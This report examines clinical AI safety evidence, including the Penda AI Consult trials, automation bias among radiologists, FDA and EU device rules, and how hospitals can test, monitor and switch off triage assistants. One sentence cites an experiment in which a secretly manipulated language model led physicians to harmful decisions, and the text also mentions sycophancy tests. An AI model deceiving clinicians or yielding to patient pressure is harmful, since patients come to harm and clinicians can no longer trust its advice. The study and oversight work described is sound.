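If serious events occur in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For all but very small samples, it is approximately:

p = 3 / n

By the rule of three, if 98 conversations contain no serious events, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate is about 3 / 98, or 3%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 conversations a year would have about 300 serious events a year, and a run of 98 conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of containing none. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 event-free conversations.

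Even the 3% limit applies only to similar patients under similar supervision. Clinic staff had already decided that none of the participants needed emergency care, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would recognise a patient who did. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone without a laptop or desktop. Patients knew a doctor was watching, which probably made them less likely to argue with AMIE or test its limits. Patients who press a model for the answer they want, as simulated patients do in sycophancy tests, could get worse advice.

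Real patients also sometimes raise concerns that the hospital didn't plan for the chatbot to handle. Two people had to leave the study during the chat because their real concern was pregnancy or mental health, although they had booked the appointment for something else. A hospital that restricts a chatbot to certain complaints therefore can't rely on the booking form to screen out the others.

### A model that checks the clinician

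Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual roles by having its clinicians see patients and write the notes while a tool called AI Consult checks their work. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but an alert about his raised heart rate prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

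AI Consult is GPT-4o with a system prompt that contains Kenyan guidelines, details of Penda's clinics and worked examples. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell, which the clinician can ignore, if it has moderate concerns. For serious concerns, it shows a red box that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

Penda had to learn when the tool should speak up and how often. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe several failed attempts:

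- The first version gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits.
- Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes.
- Early prompts produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Penda added examples to the prompt that reserved red for more serious omissions, such as missing vital signs.
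- When many clinicians used the tool at once, it became too slow to influence their decisions. Engineers reduced the average delay to under three seconds.

In January 2025, Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to receive the alerts. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. In the first month, the final check was still red in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference.

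Penda then began to coach its staff. Experienced colleagues explained the tool's strengths and limits, and each clinician learned how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with others. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. Penda had controlled the alert threshold from the start, but it had little effect on care until clinicians responded to the alerts.

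Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. The table shows how much lower the error rates were in the group with alerts.

| Type of error | First month | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues credit coaching with much of the improvement. That is plausible, but Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its prompts during the first month, so the comparison can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of these changes.

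Treatment errors remained common even with alerts. The tool prevented about one for every 14 visits, which together with the 12.7% reduction implies that raters found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without alerts and 49% with them. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29, and they could judge only what clinicians had written down. Clinicians with alerts wrote longer notes, so better record-keeping may explain some of the apparent improvement in care.

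About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

### The randomised trial with patient outcomes

A second trial at Penda, run mainly by researchers from outside the company, tested whether the alerts helped patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which included deaths and unresolved symptoms.

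Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU describes this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted number of failures was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it; at another, the numbers were 90 and 585.

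Expert reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds that reviewers considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the tool didn't significantly change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, or how often they diagnosed high blood pressure. It cost about four US cents per patient.

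The notes may have improved without better outcomes because most primary care patients recover anyway, which leaves few failures to prevent. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told reporters that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Another possible explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. The trial's results fit both explanations, but they make a large short-term benefit unlikely, since the researchers' estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

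They found no serious adverse event that the tool caused. As with AMIE, that doesn't rule out rare harm, and Agweyu and colleagues say so. Both Penda studies used versions of GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) claims that model performance is no longer the limiting factor in such projects. The Penda evidence supports this only in part, since the tool missed some dangerous errors, including a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy.

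### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

An expert panel in the randomised trial examined 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. It considered 91.8% of the alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. As most alerts were sound, the usual mistake was presumably ignoring helpful advice.

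Doctors in other studies have also gained less from a model than its own performance would suggest. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement on patient care tasks. Doctors in the NOHARM study left out many of the appropriate actions that their assistant had suggested.

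The opposite mistake is automation bias, which leads doctors to accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

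| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose a real system gave wrong suggestions for 20 of every 1,000 mammograms. At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 4 of those 20 correctly, and a very experienced one about 9. A hospital that relied on radiologists to catch the system's mistakes would therefore miss most of them, even if its radiologists were very experienced.

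The figures in clinical practice could be better or worse. The researchers simulated the AI system and made it wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and doctors may check a more reliable system less carefully. Each radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions, which controls for differences in skill, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to good or bad advice from a language model.

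*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals made much less accurate diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of automated electrocardiogram readings. When the machine wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners. For language models, the most direct evidence of this danger is the experiment by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, in which a secretly manipulated model led physicians to make many harmful decisions.

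The doctors who most need a model's help are also the most exposed to its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that benefit, and having the model reason further didn't restore it.

A model's explanations don't reliably protect doctors from its mistakes, and *Cognitive reshaping* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Showing doctors how confident a model is may not help either, since AMIE's confidence rose during conversations whether or not it was reaching the right diagnosis.

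Penda's arrangement might reduce automation bias, because clinicians form their own opinion before they see the model's output. But neither Penda study compared this order with the reverse. A clinician who has already told the patient the plan may also be too reluctant to change it.

### Review before, during or after the conversation

A hospital can put a human reviewer at different points, and the timing determines which mistakes the reviewer is able to catch.

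| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician approves advice before anyone acts on it | Dangerous or unsuitable advice | Facts that the patient never mentioned, and errors that sound convincing |
| A clinician supervises the conversation live | Unasked questions, distress and signs of an emergency | Convincing errors, and harm that appears days later |
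| Staff review cases afterwards | Repeated failures, ignored alerts and delayed harm | Harm that nobody reports |

Suppose the new mother from the Oxford trial tells a chatbot that she is tired and breathless but doesn't mention the birth. The chatbot drafts advice to rest and book a routine appointment, but breathlessness soon after a birth can mean a blood clot in the lung. A doctor asked to approve the draft may see nothing wrong, because it fits the facts in the transcript. A live supervisor could ask whether she has been pregnant recently. A reviewer who reads the case a week later, after she has been admitted to hospital, is too late to help her but can find out that the chatbot doesn't ask about pregnancy and prevent the next such case.

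Advance approval by a doctor works best when the model has gathered the right facts. In an earlier simulation, AMIE took the patient's history but gave its diagnosis and plan only to a supervising doctor. According to Brodeur and colleagues, it gave that doctor better material than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors did. In the Boston study, patients saw the possible diagnoses before their own doctor did. One doctor reported that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE mentioned lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. With advance approval, a doctor could have removed or explained the mention of lymphoma before the patient saw it.

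The doctor who is supposed to review a conversation also has to read it. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed in the Boston study, doctors said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Getting the transcripts to doctors was partly a technical problem, because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system. A hospital that says a doctor reviews every conversation should be able to show how many transcripts doctors opened before the appointment.

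Live supervision is the only arrangement that lets a clinician question the patient before the conversation ends. But it occupies a doctor for the whole chat, so it saves little labour. If one conversation in 1,000 became dangerous, doctors would have to watch about 1,000 to interrupt one, and their attention would probably drift. Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, uses a less labour-intensive compromise in which a doctor rates each reply within 15 minutes. That is quick enough for most questions about a rash, but not for a patient with a severe allergic reaction.

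Reviewing conversations afterwards costs the least per conversation and can use information that didn't exist at the time, such as test results or a later admission, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem. During the first Penda study, staff filed only 12 patient safety reports for nearly 40,000 visits, while the independent raters found treatment errors in about half of the visits they checked. Most of those errors presumably did no obvious harm, but reports alone would have given Penda a very incomplete picture of its care.

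The few reports were still valuable because they showed where the process had failed. In one, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after seeing a clinician who had access to AI Consult. The tool had issued several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing, so the case would have been a success in a test of the model's answers alone. The death occurred early in the first month, when red alerts didn't reliably appear on clinicians' screens, and Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them.

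## What should be checked before and after deployment?

At Penda, a software fault sometimes kept red alerts off clinicians' screens, and testing GPT-4o's medical answers would not have revealed it. Testing therefore has to cover the whole product in the place where people will use it. Medical device law already takes this approach, but the law works best for products that have one defined purpose and rarely change. A general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, and its supplier can replace it at short notice.

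### Which software is a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on that exclusion, dates from January. CITI Program, a training provider, outlines the four criteria that software has to meet to stay outside device regulation:

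- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
- It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
- It supports a clinician's decision without driving it.
- The clinician can understand the reasons for its recommendations.

A model that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device. Tools for patients and caregivers are generally devices too, including a triage assistant on a hospital's website. But a model that helps a doctor choose a drug may meet all four criteria, in which case FDA would not review it.

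The last criterion protects patients only if doctors check the reasons, and the mammogram experiment suggests that many wouldn't.

FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), doesn't consider it a fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions AI and that FDA issued it without asking for public comment.

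### Same model, different rules

A product's intended use is the purpose for which its maker offers it. Suppose one company sells a general chatbot that can write poems and answer a question about chest pain, and another puts the same model behind a web page headed "Do I need to go to hospital?" The web page has a medical purpose and is probably a medical device. The chatbot may not be one, even if both give the same patient the same answer.

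FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, applied this distinction when it discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. The meeting dealt with products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said that it would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency made a similar distinction in 2023. It considered a general-purpose language model unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims, but likely to be one if the developer adapted it for a medical purpose.

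It makes sense to regulate products by their intended purpose, because a company can't test a general chatbot for every use people might find for it, and search engines and encyclopedias also answer medical questions without a device licence. But a product can injure patients whatever its maker intended. Under this approach, the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people consult about their health may face fewer medical checks than a triage tool with a few thousand users.

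A disclaimer alone can't settle whether a product falls under FDA oversight. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that labels, marketing claims or functions that suggest clinical decision-making can bring even low-risk software under that oversight. A chatbot that invites users to connect their medical records is therefore harder to defend as a general product than one that only answers what people type.

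### Where general-purpose models fit badly

In a discussion paper on generative AI devices published on 18 August 2026, the FDA proposed judging the risk of each function by what the software does and what would happen if someone relied on a wrong output. The scale for what the software does runs from giving information to acting without a human. This scale works for software with a fixed function, but a conversation can move along it. A patient might begin by asking what a blood clot is and end by asking whether to go to hospital tonight. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering how to assess risk over realistic conversations, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes an answer less directive.

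Many device makers will build on a model from OpenAI, Google or another supplier and may know little about its training. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it. FDA asks which contracts and technical controls would let device makers detect and respond to a supplier's model updates.

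The agency also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite in their own applications. This would reduce duplicated paperwork, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

FDA's most unusual idea is to evaluate these products somewhat as hospitals evaluate doctors, who qualify without being tested on every situation they might meet. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that this would almost certainly require new legislation. The comparison with doctors is also imperfect, because a supplier may update a model after it has been evaluated. Exam results are also a less reliable guide to untested skills in models than in doctors, since models' licensing-exam scores didn't significantly predict their safety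 in NOHARM.

None of this is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's digital health centre, has said that the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington thinks this could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years after that.

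In 2026, FDA gave Breakthrough status to at least two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. This status is meant to speed up development and review. It does not mean that FDA has cleared either tool for sale.

### European law and a hospital's own device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also applies to devices that hospitals build themselves. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, connected a language model to its electronic records to find information, summarise documents and draft notes. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, explain that the hospital notified the Belgian medicines agency of the assistant as an in-house device. Article 5(5) of the regulation allows this if the hospital meets requirements for safety, performance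 and quality management. The assistant corresponds to class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes. In the US, a similar tool for doctors might fall outside device law.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but most hospitals still have time to prepare. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the earlier date may apply to triage tools. The Brussels hospital prepared early by documenting the assistant's intended use and known limitations, recording every version change, training its users and setting up monitoring.

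### Writing down the job

Suppose a hospital wants a triage assistant on its website. It has to decide what the assistant is for before testing anything. In FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the agency's advisers recommended describing the specific use cases, the care setting, the role of any human reviewer and the expertise users need. This hypothetical specification adds priorities and limits, which are inferred from the steering experiments.

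| Question | The hospital's rule |
|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Adults with new symptoms, in English or Spanish |
| What may it do? | Ask questions, recommend one of four levels of care and explain how to get it |
| What must it never do? | Change a medicine, interpret a scan or lower the urgency because the user insists |
| How should it weigh errors? | A missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral |
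| When must it hand over to a nurse? | Pregnancy, thoughts of suicide or an account that contradicts itself |

Each rule is specific enough for the hospital to test, unlike an instruction such as "Be safe and helpful." The rule about pregnancy also has to work when the patient booked the appointment for another reason, as happened in the Boston study of AMIE.

### Testing on local cases and patient groups

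The FDA's advisers considered it important to test a product at each site as well as on its own. Patients in a farming town have different illnesses from patients near a university, and may describe them differently. The advisers also wanted evaluators to repeat tests, look at unusual cases and report how severe the errors were.

The hospital could take 1,000 past messages from its telephone and online services and have two doctors choose the right level of care for each. Yamin and colleagues recommend testing a range of priorities, so the hospital should run the messages through the assistant several times at each of several cost ratios, say 5:1, 10:1 and 20:1. Referrals should rise with the ratio, while reading level and refusals should stay about the same. If referrals barely change, the hospital can set a threshold outside the model from its local cases or choose another product.

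If 5% of the thousand cases are emergencies, the sample contains only 50. An assistant that caught 47 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 94%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 99%. The hospital should therefore add more past emergencies to the sample.

The shortage is worse within patient groups. FDA's advisers recommended performance measures for each subgroup of intended users. If 10 of the emergencies involve Spanish speakers and the assistant catches 9, its true sensitivity for them could be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. A small hospital may need to pool cases with other hospitals to measure a gap in sensitivity between groups. Counterfactual tests need fewer cases because they compare two versions of the same message.

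Patil and colleagues recommend silent testing for high-risk uses because tests on past messages can't show how well the assistant handles current ones. In silent testing, the model runs on real cases as they arrive, but nobody caring for the patient sees its output. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* reports that the FDA is considering the same method, along with clinician review and, for some devices, clinical studies.

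Silent testing can't show whether a chat assistant's questions bring out the important facts, because patients never see or answer them. The hospital would need a limited launch under human supervision to find out. FDA's advisers discussed a similar interim phase before large-scale deployment.

### Fixing the versions and testing again

A test result applies to the exact product the hospital tested. *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels* (Bitterman, 2024), a Harvard radiation oncologist's presentation to FDA's advisers, recommended tracking prompt versions and warned that suppliers may update models without users' knowledge. The hospital should record the versions of the model and system prompt, the library the software searches, the safety filters and the settings.

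The Brussels hospital has more control than most because it runs an open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, on its own server, where nobody outside can replace it. Before changing the model, staff test the new version on medical licensing questions and the hospital's own standard tasks. A group of experienced doctors then uses it in real work for a fixed period, and their feedback determines whether it is released to all users. The hospital can trace each answer to the version that produced it.

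This procedure is sensible, although the licensing questions probably add little. The local tasks and the doctors' trial are more likely to reveal a change that matters. But the hospital didn't control every instruction, because radiotherapy doctors soon developed prompts that worked well and shared them informally. If such a prompt becomes part of routine work, the hospital should test and record it like any other.

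A hospital that buys access to a commercial model can ask for advance notice of updates and the right to keep the old version for a while. When a supplier won't disclose an exact version, Patil and colleagues suggest recording the dates of use and keeping a snapshot of representative outputs. The hospital can go further and run the same 200 test cases every night. If about six answers normally change from one night to the next and 24 change one night, the product has probably changed. This check is an inference from the available advice, but it would cost little and would not rely on the supplier to report changes honestly.

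Bitterman recommends regular checks with test sets that are both locked and up to date. A single set can't be both when medical guidelines change, so the hospital can keep one set unchanged to detect changes in the product and revise another whenever treatment changes. It should rerun both sets, and the tests by patient group, after every change to the model or prompt, because fixing one problem can create another, as the side effects of steering show.

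### When users stop reporting problems

The Brussels hospital also asked its users to report bad answers. They could rate any answer, choose a reason such as "omission" and add a comment. The project team reviewed the reports. A one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians came before the launch to doctors, nurses and students across the hospital.

| | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One month | 8 May to 13 October 2025 |
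| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Positive / negative | 25 / 22 | 90 / 100 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |

The number of conversations grew about 31-fold, but the number of ratings grew only fourfold. Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. A busy doctor also has little reason to rate an answer that seems good enough.

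The ratings that users did submit were useful. The most common reason for a negative rating was that the answer left something out, and comments helped the team discover that the assistant couldn't access pathology results. But a positive rating didn't mean the answer was correct. One physician approved an answer while commenting that it had reported an eye operation inaccurately. Another approved an answer that suggested a bone check the physician considered irrelevant for a patient on that cancer drug.

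A lack of bad ratings is almost no evidence that a model is safe, because users rate so few answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 was dangerous. Users sent 20,225 messages during routine use, so they would have received about 20 dangerous answers. If they rated these as rarely as other answers, there would be only about a 17% chance that even one was rated. If dangerous answers were five times as likely to be rated, the chance would rise to about 62%, but the hospital would still expect a rating for only about one of the 20.

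Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing a sample of conversations or having a second model look for unsafe answers. Reviewing a random sample works for common errors but would rarely find an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers. A second model can screen every answer. Suppose 20 of 20,000 answers are dangerous, and the second model flags 18 of them and 2% of the others. Staff would then read about 420 answers instead of 20,000, which at three minutes each would take 21 hours instead of 1,000.

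The screening model will miss some errors, especially if it shares the first model's weaknesses. Staff should also read a random sample of the answers it didn't flag. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists monitoring methods that FDA is considering, including clinicians' review of samples, repeated benchmark tests, and checks for gradual changes in performance.

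The hospital could also count the people whom the triage assistant told to stay at home but who arrived in the emergency department within three days. This is an inference too, and the count would miss anyone who went to another hospital. FDA's advisers likewise wanted monitoring to include clinical outcomes and corrections by health professionals.

### Deciding when to switch it off

A hospital should choose its stopping rules before launch, when nobody yet depends on the assistant. The rules suggested here are an inference from the measures above. Closing the service after the first missed emergency would be too strict. If 500 users a year have an emergency and the assistant catches 95%, it will miss about 25 a year, or two a month, even when it works as planned. Seven or more misses in one month would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so seven would be a reasonable threshold for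 stopping the service to investigate.

Other events, however rare, should stop the service immediately. One is an unannounced model change that alters the answers to the nightly emergency cases. Another is a repeatable failure, such as a crisis message that disappears whenever a patient mentions normal blood tests. A single case of such a failure is enough because the same fault will affect the next patient too.

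Someone on duty at night and at weekends needs the authority to switch the assistant off, and patients need another way to get help when it is off. If the hospital has closed its nurse telephone line, switching off the assistant could do more harm than leaving it on.

### What the checks cost and whether they delay useful tools

The Brussels hospital paid $400,000 for its server, which it also uses for research, model training and automated coding of medical records. Griot and colleagues estimate that a smaller model for a similar assistant could run on hardware costing less than $50,000. Hospitals also need staff time. Preparing the first test alone takes a combined 167 hours if two doctors each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 local cases.

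Monitoring can also reduce patients' privacy. Griot and colleagues sorted the pilot conversations by purpose using only the first message and an automatic title, to protect patients' anonymity. A reviewer has to read much more of each conversation to judge whether the answers were safe.

Large hospitals can afford these costs more easily. The American Hospital Association warns that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI systems, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. If every hospital has to run every check itself, the patients who find it hardest to see a doctor may be the last to benefit. FDA's advisers suggested registries or non-profit bodies that would send performance data back to community hospitals. Suppliers could also run the general tests once, so that each hospital only has to run a few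 local ones.

Businesses worry about delay, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. Its members include device manufacturers and model suppliers, who would bear much of the cost. Public Citizen, a consumer group, urged FDA in 2024 to make its requirements stricter. FDA's paper raises the possible compromise of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

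Whether that compromise is safe depends on how quickly monitoring finds a fault. Suppose four in five triage tools are sound and each prevents two serious injuries a month, while the fifth has a hidden fault and causes five a month. A two-month test that found every fault would delay the sound tools, which would have prevented an average of 3.2 injuries per tool tested in that time (0.8 × 2 × 2). If staff would otherwise take six months to notice the fault, the test would prevent an average of six injuries per tool (0.2 × 5 × 6) and be worth the delay. If monitoring would reveal the fault within a month, the test would prevent an average of one at most, and launching sooner would be better. A hospital that relies on voluntary ratings has little reason to expect such quick detection.
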